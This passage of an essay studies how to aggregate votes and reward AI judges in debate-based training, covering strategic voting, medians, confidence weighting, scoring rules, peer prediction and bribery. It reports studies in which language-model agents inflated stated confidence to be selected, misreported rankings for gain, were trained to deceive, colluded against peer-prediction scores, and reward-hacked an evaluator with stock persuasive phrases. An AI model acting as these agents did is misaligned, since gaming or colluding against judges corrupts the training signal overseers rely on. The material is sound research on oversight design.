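The overall figures understate the problem for training, because the extra errors all favour the same debater. One partisan judge raises the overall error rate by only 2.5 points but triples Alice's chance of winning with a wrong answer.

Partisan judges on opposite sides cancel each other out. If one judge always votes for Alice and another always votes for Bob, the other five decide, and they are wrong 5.8% of the time whichever debater is right. Han and colleagues describe the smallest case, in which one of three voters always accepts, another always rejects, and the third does best by following the evidence. So a designer who can't find neutral judges could reasonably choose equal numbers from each side.

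Milder leanings change results too. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of four model families with panels in which one judge came from the same family as one of the two candidates. The winner differed in 18.5% of comparisons. Favouritism probably doesn't explain all of this, because dropping one family from a balanced panel also changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

### Three or more answers

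Some questions have several plausible answers, and a designer may want a panel to choose among three debaters. With three debaters, even the limited protection of majority rule is lost. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved by Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, covers rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings of three or more options. If the same rankings always produce the same winner, every option can win under some set of rankings, and no single voter always gets their first choice, then in at least one situation some voter does better by submitting a false ranking.

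Splitting the contest into two-sided debates doesn't avoid this. Suppose Alice debates Bob, and the winner then debates Frank. Three judges decide each debate by majority, and they rank the debaters as follows.

| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Frank | Alice | Bob |
| Dev | Bob | Frank | Alice |
| Erin | Alice | Bob | Frank |

If everyone votes sincerely, Alice beats Bob with the votes of Carla and Erin, then loses to Frank, whom Carla and Dev both prefer. If Erin votes for Bob in the first debate instead, Bob wins it and then beats Frank with the votes of Dev and Erin. By voting against Alice, her favourite, Erin gets her second choice instead of her third.

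Erin could do this without being a partisan. If the rankings reflect how likely each judge thinks each debater is to be right, Erin votes against the answer she finds most convincing to keep out the one she finds least convincing (leaving aside anything she might infer from her colleagues' votes). A third answer can therefore make honest judges misreport where two answers wouldn't.

The theorem shows only that such situations exist. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures how powerful a lie can be by counting how many extra copies of the voter's honest ballot would have had the same effect. In one of its examples, with four candidates, a single false ranking changes the winner under two common rules. Borda gives candidates points according to their place in each ranking, and instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. Two extra honest ballots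 would have achieved as much under Borda, but under instant runoff with 101 voters, even 23 would not have been enough. A rule that looks hard to manipulate on average may still give one well-placed liar a lot of power.

### Drawing a judge by lot

The theorem doesn't apply to rules that use chance. In the simplest of these, every judge names an answer, then one judge is drawn at random and that judge's answer is adopted. A judge's answer matters only if that judge is drawn, and then it becomes the verdict, so nobody gains by naming anything but their first choice. In the three-way contest above, Erin would name Alice.

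Drawing one judge's verdict by lot is usually less accurate than majority rule because it discards the other judges' opinions. With seven independent judges who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 96.7% of the time and the lot 80%. The lot also doesn't make a partisan judge vote honestly. If one of the seven is a partisan, that judge decides a seventh of the verdicts, and accuracy falls to 76%, compared with 94% under majority rule. With two possible answers, the lot is more accurate than majority rule only when partisans for the same side hold a majority of the seats. If they hold four of the seven, majority rule is right half the time and the lot 63% of the time.

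For training, though, a designer can keep the incentives of drawing one judge by lot without the noise. If the drawn judge's vote decides who gets a reward of 1, each debater's expected reward is the share of judges who voted for that debater. Giving each debater that share directly, as the Google DeepMind team did with its eight votes, produces the same average reward. A judge who wants one of three debaters to have a high expected reward then has no reason to vote for another. To save money, a designer can also draw the judge before the debate and have only that judge read it.

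### How language models vote

There is little evidence so far on whether AI judges would find profitable lies. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* describes a careful test but reports no results for any language model.

The test consists of 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates. The model receives a ranking to treat as its own preferences, the other four ballots, the order for breaking ties, and the voting rule, which is one of five, including Borda and instant runoff. In half of the elections, the model can get a winner it prefers by misreporting its ranking. The prompt comes in four versions. One tells the model to vote according to its true preferences, one tells it to get the best winner it can, one reminds it that honest voting matters, and one asks it to act as an expert on voting theory. Giving four models every version of every election makes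 9,600 planned responses.

The benchmark measures how often a model finds a profitable lie when there is one, how often it finds the best one, how often it tries and gains nothing, and how often it misreports when no lie could help. The only published figures are for simple programs. A program that always votes sincerely never finds a profitable lie, and one that checks every possible ballot always finds one if it exists. Filling in valid ballots at random finds a profitable lie 22% of the time, so a model must do clearly better than that to show any skill. Random ballots succeed least often under Borda (13%) and most often under instant runoff (30%), but the order may be different for skilled manipulators. *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2024) trained small neural networks to manipulate elections and found that Borda was comparatively easy to manipulate and instant runoff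 was hard when the networks had little information about the other ballots.

No election in the benchmark has more than 120 possible ballots, so a capable model could probably try them all. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can pursue a preference it was given, not that it has its own preference about who wins a debate.

In *PoliticalSim*, Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models each play 100 voters choosing among seven invented parties. The simulated voters voted, saw the totals, and voted again. The researchers tracked the effective number of candidates, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares, so two candidates with half the votes each count as 2. When only one candidate could win, this number fell from 2.59–4.61 in the first round to 1.48–2.45 in the second. Political scientists expect it to settle near 2 as voters abandon candidates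 who can't win.

This may not be strategic voting, though it looks like it. The prompt hinted heavily at that behavior by explaining wasted votes, allowing strategic voting and naming the likely winner. Votes also became more concentrated under proportional representation, where voters have less reason to desert small parties because those parties can win seats. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 1.48, well below 2, which suggests that its voters were joining the winning side. Carro and colleagues saw AI judges yield to majorities in a similar way.

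Somewhat better evidence comes from matching, where a mechanism pairs agents with partners according to the rankings they submit. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents who misreported their rankings under the manipulable Boston mechanism got partners they preferred, but misreporting often backfired under a more complicated mechanism. So language models can exploit a rule that rewards lying, at least when the rule is simple enough and they know everyone's preferences. That is a reason to take the theory seriously for AI judges, though nobody has run the same test on a panel judging debates.

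### Averages and medians

A designer can ask each judge for the probability that Alice is right, rather than just a vote. Suppose five judges report these probabilities, and Alice wins if the combined figure is at least 0.5. Their honest reports are 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. The designer could combine them by taking the mean or the median, which is the middle report when all five are in order.

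| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Judge at 0.60 reports 1 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Judge at 0.30 reports 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

With honest reports, Alice loses under both rules. If the judge who believes 0.60 reports 1, the mean rises above the threshold and Alice wins under that rule. She still loses under the median, which doesn't change because that judge was already above the middle. But if the judge who believes 0.30 secretly wants Alice to win and reports 1, that report moves past the middle and raises the median to 0.50, so Alice wins under either rule.

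With an odd number of judges, the median is strategy-proof if each judge wants the panel's figure to be as close as possible to the figure they believe. The judge at 0.30 thinks the median of 0.40 is too high, but a false report can only leave it in place or raise it. Likewise, the judge at 0.60 thinks it is too low but can only leave it in place or lower it. A partisan for Alice wants a figure of 1 whatever the evidence, and the rule allows that judge to report 1.

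Dietrich and List (2026) prove in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the median can't be manipulated, but they define manipulation only as a judge moving the panel's figure towards the judge's own sincere estimate. The judge who believed 0.30 decided the debate with a lie that moved the figure from 0.40 to 0.50, away from that estimate, so the lie doesn't count as manipulation under their definition.

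The mean is worse because it gives even judges who don't care who wins a reason to exaggerate. A judge who believes the probability is 0.60, and wants the panel's result to match, should report 1 because that brings the mean closer to 0.60. The other judges have the same incentive. If all five exaggerate as far as they can, they end up reporting 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The mean is then 0.40, no judge can bring it closer to their own belief, and none of the reports is useful as a probability.

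When the panel has an even number of judges, the usual practice of averaging the two middle reports lets a judge manipulate the result again. If two judges believe 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.5, but the first can lower it to 0.4 by reporting 0.2. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, describe a remedy from the economist Hervé Moulin, which is to add a fictitious voter with a fixed report. Always taking the lower of the two middle reports also works, though it slightly favours Bob.

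For a yes-or-no verdict, taking the median of the reported probabilities gives the same result as majority rule. The median of five reports is at least 0.5 exactly when three or more of them are at least 0.5, so the verdict depends only on which side of 0.5 each report falls on.

If the debater's reward is the combined figure, the median may protect less against a partisan judge than the mean. Suppose five judges' honest reports are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. If one of the judges at 0.1 is partisan and reports 1 instead, the mean rises from 0.42 to 0.60, but the median rises from 0.1 to 0.9. One partisan can barely move the median when honest judges roughly agree, but when they fall into two camps, the median becomes as sensitive as a split vote.

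Scores from different judges may not mean the same thing, either. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges scoring medical answers, found some self-preference in every judge and notes that half a point from a generous judge doesn't mean the same as half a point from a strict one. Qwen 3.5 122B inflated the scores of its own answers more than any other judge except Gemini Flash did. Yet those answers had a win rate of only 30.2% in its own rankings, because they were too far behind the others for the inflation to matter. Averaging the panel's raw scores would have carried that inflation into the result, while using only rankings would mostly have avoided it.

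### Several scores at once

Judges may also score an answer on several qualities at once, such as correctness, coherence and helpfulness. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) adapts the median to panels of AI judges that do this. It treats each judge's scores as a point in space and finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. The calculation starts from the mean, weights each judge by 1 divided by their distance from it, takes the weighted mean, and repeats from the new point until the result settles. Judges far from the consensus end up with little weight. If the judges score only one quality, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

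The method assumes that each judge has some probability of failing on a given item, and that the average of these probabilities across the panel is below one half. A failed judge may report anything at all. If at least a share 1 − α of the judges' points lie within a distance r of the true scores, the geometric median lies within:

r × (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

With 30% of the judges corrupted, the result is at most 1.11r from the truth. With 45% corrupted, it is at most 1.74r away, and this bound grows without limit as the corrupted fraction α approaches one half. On a panel of three, the method can tolerate one corrupted judge but not two.

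An average failure rate below one half doesn't ensure that a majority is sound in any particular debate. If three judges each fail independently in 30% of debates, at least two fail in about 22% of debates. If one misleading argument causes all the failures, all three fail in the same 30% of debates, and the panel is no safer than a single judge.

That possibility is the main one the independence assumption leaves out. RoPoLL's basic guarantee requires judges to be independent once the true scores are fixed, and requires judges who haven't failed to be right on average. A debater who exploits a weakness shared by the whole panel violates both conditions, and so do copies of one model voting as a bloc. Acharya and colleagues say the guarantee also doesn't cover judges who discuss or debate with one another, or judges of unequal quality.

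They do extend it to judges whose errors are all equally correlated, but the extension gives only a weak guarantee. The distance limit stays the same and holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(β²m), where m is the effective number of votes and β is a safety margin smaller than one half. This lower bound is above zero only if m is greater than 4. At the correlations that Acharya and colleagues measured, three judges count as about 1.5 effective votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would count as only about 2.2.

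The case for RoPoLL therefore rests on its experiments, which used 13 open-weight judges and replaced some of their scores with bad ones. When the bad scores were random extremes within the permitted scale, RoPoLL's error was about 19% lower than averaging's. Its error was orders of magnitude lower when bad scores could fall far outside the scale, but a designer can prevent such scores by rejecting any that are out of range. Averaging did better when the errors were ordinary noise. The experiments corrupted each judge's scores separately, so they don't test a weakness that judges share.

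RoPoLL also does nothing to make judges honest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare the geometric median to a tug-of-war in which every judge pulls towards their own point with the same force, and the result rests where the forces balance. A judge can't pull harder by exaggerating, so no minority can drag the result wherever it likes. But when each judge gives two or more scores, a judge can gain by changing the direction of the pull. In a simple example, honest reporting leaves the result up to 15% further from the judge's target than a well-chosen lie would, and in contrived cases the advantage has no upper limit. The geometric median is no better than a majority vote when each judge gives only a verdict on who won the debate.

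### Votes weighted by confidence

Weighting votes by confidence made Carro and colleagues' human panels slightly more accurate, but those participants had no reason to exaggerate their confidence. Suppose Erin votes for Alice with a stated confidence of 65 out of 100, while Carla and Dev vote for Bob with 50 and 45. Bob wins 95 to 65. If Erin claims 100 instead, Alice wins 100 to 95. Under majority rule, Bob would win two to one whatever confidence Erin stated.

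The weights therefore favour judges who overstate their confidence, so a partisan who always claims to be certain has more influence than a judge who honestly reports being unsure.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how readily language models do this when they benefit from it. Six agents each offered a contribution to answering a web query and stated how confident they were that it was relevant. The system used the two contributions with the highest stated confidence. The researchers kept the contributions and evidence fixed and asked each agent to report its confidence again under different descriptions of the incentives. When selection carried a benefit, stated confidence rose by 0.218 on a 0-to-1 scale compared with a neutral request, and 95.8% of eligible agents moved past the cut-off for selection. Adding a penalty for inaccurate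 reports reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cut-off.

The penalty was too weak because it grows with the square of the exaggeration, so a small overstatement is barely penalized, while crossing the cut-off brings the whole benefit. An agent just below the cut-off will nearly always gain by exaggerating enough to cross it. A judge whose side is slightly behind in a weighted vote faces the same choice. The comparison is imperfect because these agents were competing for selection and had read exactly what it was worth to them. A judge with no stated payoff might not exaggerate at all.

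A designer who wants to keep the weights can restrict their range. If the largest weight is less than twice the smallest, one judge can never outvote two. With weights limited to between 45 and 75, Erin's vote counts for 75 when she falsely claims certainty, and she still loses to two opposing judges with a combined weight of 95. Basing the weights on each judge's record on questions with known answers is safer, because a judge can't inflate that record when voting.

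### Questions split into premises

Debates often turn on several smaller points, and it seems natural to have the panel vote on each. This can produce contradictory verdicts even when every judge is consistent and honest. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) presents the standard example, called the discursive dilemma, as a court case. A defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The three judges' votes might look like this:

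| Judge | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dev | Yes | No | No |
| Erin | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In a contract case, a majority of judges can find that the contract was valid, and a majority can find that the defendant broke it, yet a majority can still find the defendant not liable. The same can happen in a debate over a two-step solution if Dev objects to one step and Erin objects to the other.

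The designer has to choose which votes count. The defendant isn't liable if the panel votes only on the conclusion, but is liable if the panel votes on the two premises and derives the conclusion from them. Voting on premises has an advantage in accuracy. Suppose three judges are each right about each step of a solution 80% of the time, independently, and half of the solutions are good while the other half contain one bad step. Voting on the steps gives the right verdict 85% of the time, compared with 82% for voting on the conclusion.

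But premise votes are easy to manipulate. Erin believes the defendant isn't liable, because she thinks there was no valid contract. If she votes honestly, the panel finds the defendant liable. If she falsely votes that the defendant didn't break the contract, she and Dev form a majority on that point, and the panel finds the defendant not liable. Dev could do the same by falsely voting that the contract was invalid. Both could do this without being partisans, because each only wants the verdict they think is right.

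Whether this counts as manipulation depends on what judges care about, and *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (2012) notes that the field has no standard definition of manipulation. Erin's lie replaces a finding she agrees with by one she thinks is false. That leaves her worse off if she cares about the verdict on each premise, but not if she cares only about liability.

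Dietrich and List prove that when a panel must settle three or more connected questions, every decision rule that meets four conditions has this difficulty. The rule must handle every combination of individually consistent reports, always produce consistent verdicts, treat all judges alike, and treat competing sets of answers alike. Under any such rule, some judge can, in some situation, move the verdict on a question towards their own view by misreporting.

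The proof first shows that any rule that prevents such lies must have two properties. The verdict on each question must depend only on the reports about that question, since otherwise a judge could change it by lying about something else, and it must stay the same when another judge comes to agree with it. Dietrich and List then show that no rule with these two properties can meet the four demands when three or more questions are connected. Taking a separate majority vote on each question has both properties but fails the demand for consistent verdicts, as the court case shows. They had already covered the yes-or-no case in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007). The 2026 theorems extend this work to questions with numerical answers, and the authors compare the result to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

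Their numerical example shows that medians have the same problem. Three experts estimate a country's output per worker at 116,000, 87,000 and 106,000 euros, and its number of workers at 25, 39 and 26 million. Multiplying the two medians, 106,000 and 26 million, gives a total output of 2,756 billion euros. The second expert's estimates imply 3,393 billion. By claiming that output per worker is 116,000 instead of 87,000, that expert raises the median output per worker to 116,000 and the total to 3,016 billion. The lie moves the total closer to what the expert believes, even though it moves the median output per worker further away.

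*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) proves that finding a misreport that benefits the judge under premise voting is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. This difficulty gives little protection when a debate has only a few premises. When a solution needs every step to be right, a judge who wants to reject it can vote against every step without calculating anything.

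If every judge behaves this way, premise voting becomes a vote on the conclusion. Each judge approves every step if they think the solution is good and rejects every step if they think it is bad, so the majority on each step matches the majority on the whole solution. In the two-step example, accuracy falls from 85% to 82%, so a designer loses little by trying premise votes with judges who want the right answer. The bigger loss is the record of which step failed, because the judges no longer report it truthfully. A partisan for Alice does more damage. If a panel of three has one partisan and two judges who vote honestly on each step, it passes 35% of bad solutions under premise voting, compared with 29% when it votes only on the conclusion.

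## Rewarding accurate judges and resisting bribes

No method of counting votes gives judges a reason to be accurate, but a designer can reward judges who turn out to be right. Someone who wants a particular verdict can also pay judges, so the designer's reward has to motivate accuracy even when judges are offered other payments.

### Scores that favour honest probabilities

A scoring rule turns a judge's reported probability and the true answer into a number. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) calls a rule proper if an honest report gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. Paying all judges $5 whatever they report is proper, but it gives them no reason to be accurate.

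The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. The score is the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability that the judge gave to the right answer. A judge who was certain and right scores 0, a judge who said 0.5 scores −1, and a judge who was nearly certain and wrong scores far lower. Suppose Erin believes that Alice is right with probability 0.8. If she reports r, her expected score is:

0.8 × log₂ r + 0.2 × log₂(1 − r)

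| Erin's report | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.85 |
| 0.8 | −0.72 |
| 0.9 | −0.79 |
| 0.99 | −1.34 |

No other report does better, because as r increases, the first term rises at a rate proportional to 0.8/r and the second falls at a rate proportional to 0.2/(1 − r). The rise is larger when r is below 0.8, the fall is larger when r is above 0.8, and the two are equal at 0.8. The same argument works for any belief.

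A rule that looks just as reasonable can reward overstated confidence. If Erin's score were the probability she gave to the right answer, her expected score would be 0.2 + 0.6r, which is highest when she claims to be certain (r = 1).

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the logarithmic rule with human judges, who read debates about short stories they hadn't seen. After each round, the judge reported a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The final score was:

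log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

The penalty for continuing depends only on the number of rounds, so it gives the judge no reason to misreport. It does affect when the judge should stop, because another round is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to raise the score by more than 0.05. A judge who is 99.5% sure should always stop, since learning the truth for certain would raise the expected score by only about 0.045. The debaters' scores depended on the probability the judge gave to their side. They had no penalty for length, because a debater who expected to lose might then have tried to lose quickly.

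Judges in these debates were right 84% of the time, and their probabilities were fairly accurate except when they were very confident. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round or right after changing sides, which suggests that judges were too impatient or that the penalty for further rounds was too high. The judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their scores, so their incentive to score well was a place on a leaderboard. A judge who cares only about coming first may gamble on extreme probabilities instead of aiming for a high average score.

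### What payment means for a model

An AI judge's score serves as a reward during training, and an algorithm uses it to adjust the model so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Saying that a judge "gains" by lying therefore means that training would push the model towards lying, whether or not the model ever thinks about gains. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) make the same translation in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. If honesty is an equilibrium under some system of payments, honest behaviour is a local optimum when those payments become the training reward. Training that starts near honesty should stay there, but it may settle on other behaviour if it starts elsewhere.

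After training ends, the reward no longer affects the judge, which keeps the habits it learnt. A payoff mentioned in its instructions can still influence it, as happened with the agents that exaggerated their confidence to be selected. The logarithmic rule also requires the right answer, so a designer can apply it only to questions with known answers and has to hope that the judge will be honest on the rest.

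### A judge with a stake in the verdict

A proper score makes honesty optimal only for a judge who cares about nothing but her score. Suppose Erin is the sole judge, Alice wins if Erin reports at least 0.5, and Erin wants Alice to win. If Erin's honest report would be below 0.5, the winning report that lowers her expected score least is exactly 0.5.

| Erin's real belief that Alice is right | Expected score if honest | Expected score if she reports 0.5 | Cost of the lie |
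|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.993 | −1 | 0.007 |
| 0.40 | −0.971 | −1 | 0.029 |
| 0.30 | −0.881 | −1 | 0.119 |
| 0.20 | −0.722 | −1 | 0.278 |
| 0.10 | −0.469 | −1 | 0.531 |

If a win for Alice is worth 0.1 to Erin, she lies whenever her belief is between about 0.32 and 0.5. On a panel, she would first multiply that 0.1 by the chance that her vote is pivotal, as in the earlier condition for a profitable lie.

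Making the score ten times as large narrows the range to between 0.44 and 0.5 but doesn't eliminate it, because the expected score Erin loses by lying falls to zero as her belief approaches 0.5. The remaining lies do the least harm, since she has little idea who is right in those debates, but they all favour Alice.

The designer could instead cancel the stake. Boutilier's compensation rules, from *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), pay experts for what they lose when the decision goes against their wishes. Here the designer would pay Erin 0.1 whenever Bob wins, leaving her indifferent between the debaters and free to maximise her score. This works only if the designer knows the stake, since paying Erin 0.3 would make her favour Bob. Han and colleagues leave such payments out of their model of voting for a similar reason: the usual methods assume people don't care about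 the outcome, but voters do.

### When the verdict hides the truth

Sometimes the designer learns the truth only if the panel reaches a particular verdict. For example, if the panel accepts an answer, people use it and find out whether it works, but they may never find out whether a rejected answer would have worked.

If the designer applies the logarithmic rule to accepted answers and gives a score of 0 when the judge rejects one, the judge does best by rejecting everything, because no accepted answer can score above 0. Adding 1 to the score for accepted answers solves this. A judge who believes an answer is probably right then expects more than 0 from getting it accepted, and one who believes it is probably wrong expects at most 0. But every rejected answer still scores 0, so the judge has no incentive to distinguish a hopeless answer from one that nearly passed.

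Choosing between two uncertain answers is harder. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that also applies to debate. Suppose Alice's answer would work with probability 0.5 and Bob's with probability 0.25. The designer adopts the answer the judge rates higher, then scores the judge on how that answer turns out. If the judge is honest, the designer adopts Alice's answer and the judge expects a score of −1. If the judge claims Alice's answer has only a 0.2 chance of working, the designer adopts Bob's and the judge expects −0.81. The judge gains by getting the designer to adopt the worse answer because its failure is easier to predict.

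Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the designer always adopts the answer that looks best. Chen and colleagues show that an expert may also lie to steer the decision toward an option where they can score by correcting an earlier forecast. In their example, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, and each expert is scored on how much they improve on the previous forecast. That forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert scores 0 because they didn't change the wind forecast. If the expert instead says that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to score 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. Judges who vote in turn and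 earn credit for improving on earlier reports would have the same incentive to lie.

Chen and colleagues prove that a designer who wants strictly honest forecasts for every option must give every option some chance of selection. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes the matching adjustment, which divides each score by the probability of selecting the option that was chosen. If the designer adopts the judge's favourite 90% of the time and the other answer 10% of the time, a score on the favourite is multiplied by 1.11 and a score on the other by 10. The judge's expected total is then the same whichever answer is the favourite, so the judge gains nothing by steering the decision.

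The drawback is that the designer adopts the worse answer in one case out of ten. Hudson adds that few people could commit to adopting a sufficiently bad answer, and that using very small probabilities requires very large amounts of training data. Debate has an advantage over investment here, because a designer can often test a rejected answer without using it.

Hudson's own solution is to have two or more judges compete. Each judge's score is its accuracy on the chosen answer minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores sum to zero. The designer takes the most favourable forecast for each answer and adopts the answer with the best one. In the example above, if one judge falsely rates Alice's answer at 0.2 while the other honestly says 0.5, the designer still adopts Alice's answer. The liar expects a score of −0.32 and the honest judge 0.32. A lie that changed the decision wouldn't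 help either, because both judges could predict Bob's answer equally well. In a toy environment, training on this score improved the forecasts and the decisions, and could remove manipulation that a model had already learnt.

The method assumes that judges compete. If two copies of one model tell the same lie, their scores cancel, so copies with a common stake in the verdict can lie without penalty. The designer should use unrelated judges, or keep a score that depends only on the truth.

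*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats these remedies as different ways to get an outcome that the judge's own advice hasn't shaped. If the designer can observe such an outcome directly, an ordinary proper score is enough. The designer can also ask only for a recommendation. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed paying the expert in proportion to the resulting benefit, but the designer must then put a number on that benefit.

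Even perfectly honest judges answer only the question put to them. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) compares two actions with the following possible results.

| Result | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 5% | 20% |

If the decision maker asks only about success and failure, the second action looks better, with a 75% chance of success against 70% for the first. But it also has four times the risk of a major failure, and knowing that would change the decision. A panel that reports only whether an answer is right could leave out the same kind of information.

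### Paying judges to agree

Designers use debate largely on questions whose answers they can't check, so they may have only the judges' reports to base rewards on. The obvious reward is a point for voting with the majority. Suppose Carla, Dev and Erin vote honestly and are each right 80% of the time, independently. Each then earns the point 84% of the time. If all three instead vote for Alice in every debate without reading it, each earns the point every time. Both strategies are equilibria, but always voting for Alice earns the judges more points.

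The consensus game, an earlier method, rewards a model that writes answers and a model that checks them when the two agree. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object that the checker may earn more by approving an answer it can see is wrong.

Researchers have trained problem-solving models with similar rewards, sampling several answers and rewarding the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that on a single question, such training pushes the model towards always giving its most likely answer, even if that answer is wrong. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, point to evidence that long training on rewards like these can lead to reward hacking and a collapse in performance. In their own experiments, some models improved without known answers,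 mainly those with a lot of earlier training in the subject. Qwen models improved on mathematics and science but not on graph problems, and Llama models generally didn't improve.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains how such training can work even when many of the majority answers are wrong. A question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question, and the rest comes from training on other questions. Wrong labels cancel out in a large enough batch if they push the model in unrelated directions, but no batch size removes the error if they push in the same direction. In the experiments, wrong majority answers became right about three times as often as they would have through resampling alone, though training on true answers still did better. These results are less encouraging for panels of AI judges, because the errors of Kohli's nine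 judges shared a direction.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction tries to reward information instead of agreement. In the version that Qiu and colleagues use, a third model, the predictor, estimates what Dev will report, first without and then with Carla's report. Carla's score is the improvement:

log₂ P(Dev's report, given Carla's) − log₂ P(Dev's report)

If the judges are honest and right 80% of the time, and Alice is right in half of the debates, Dev votes for Alice 50% of the time overall and 68% of the time when Carla does. Carla scores 0.44 when they agree and −0.64 when they disagree, for an average of 0.10. The table compares this with other ways of voting. It assumes that the predictor knows how often the judges agree but can't read the debate.

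| How the judges vote | Carla's average score |
|---|---|
| All honestly | 0.10 |
| Carla alone reverses every vote, and the predictor expects honesty | −0.30 |
| All for Alice every time | 0 |
| All reverse every vote | 0.10 |
| All for whichever side wrote more | 1 |

A judge no longer gains by voting for Alice every time, because the predictor already forecasts Dev's report correctly. But two bad equilibria remain. In one, every judge reverses every vote, and the reports are as informative about one another as honest ones. The designer can catch this with a few questions whose answers are known. The other, in the last row, is more worrying, because judges who all follow some superficial cue agree perfectly and earn ten times as much as honest judges.

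Qiu and colleagues prove that under their assumptions no equilibrium gives judges a higher score than honesty does. The theorem doesn't cover the cue, because the cue gives the judges shared information besides their private opinions. A predictor that reads the debate could use the cue to predict Dev's vote without Carla's help, which would bring the score back to 0. Judges built from one model probably share many such cues, including ones the designer hasn't thought of.

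Chen, Zhu and colleagues use a method that needs no predictor. For each pair of judges, it divides the debates into two sets and counts the four combinations of votes in each. Within each set, it multiplies the number of debates in which both judges chose Alice by the number in which both chose Bob, then subtracts the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. The payment is the product of the two sets' results.

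With 50 debates in each set, two honest judges who are right 80% of the time would typically agree on Alice 17 times and on Bob 17 times, and disagree 8 times each way. Each set gives 17 × 17 − 8 × 8 = 225, so the reward is 225 × 225 = 50,625. A judge who always votes for Alice gets 0. A judge who reverses every vote gets −225 in each set, and the product is the same 50,625 that an honest judge gets. Two judges who vote by argument length get 625 × 625 = 390,625. During training, the method keeps judges close to a truthful starting point, which should help against reversal. The team reports accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods on standard question sets.

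Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction could undo the effects of training a model to deceive. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well. Small predictors were better than large ones at telling honest answers from deceptive ones, perhaps because a predictor that can't solve the problem has to rely on the other models' answers.

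The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy varied a lot by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two of the four models were deceptive. A smaller predictor did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The theorems cover one model that deceives alone, not several that collude.

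A few known answers may help more than a cleverer reward formula. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned rewards when an evaluator approved its solutions. Its accuracy eventually collapsed as it learnt to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Showing the evaluator the true answer on 10% of the questions, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. The experiment trained the model that solved the problems, not the evaluator, so nobody has yet shown that 1% is enough to keep judges honest.

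### Bribes that may cost nothing

An outsider can sometimes buy judges' votes with small bribes, because each judge's vote may be unlikely to change the outcome. In *Buying voters* (2024), a committee member sells a vote if the bribe exceeds the member's loss from the briber's proposal passing, multiplied by the chance that the member's vote decides the outcome. Suppose three members' losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a briber offers 0.1 for each vote. In one equilibrium, each member has about a 26% chance of selling, and the proposal passes 17% of the time. In another, each has a 94% chance of selling, and it passes 99% of the time. In a third, everyone sells, because no member's vote can change the outcome once the other two have sold theirs. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what the members expect each other to do.

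In *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, Newman (2023) finds the same weakness in blockchains. Dividing power among many participants can make bribery cheaper because each participant barely affects whether the attack succeeds, and the others bear most of the harm.

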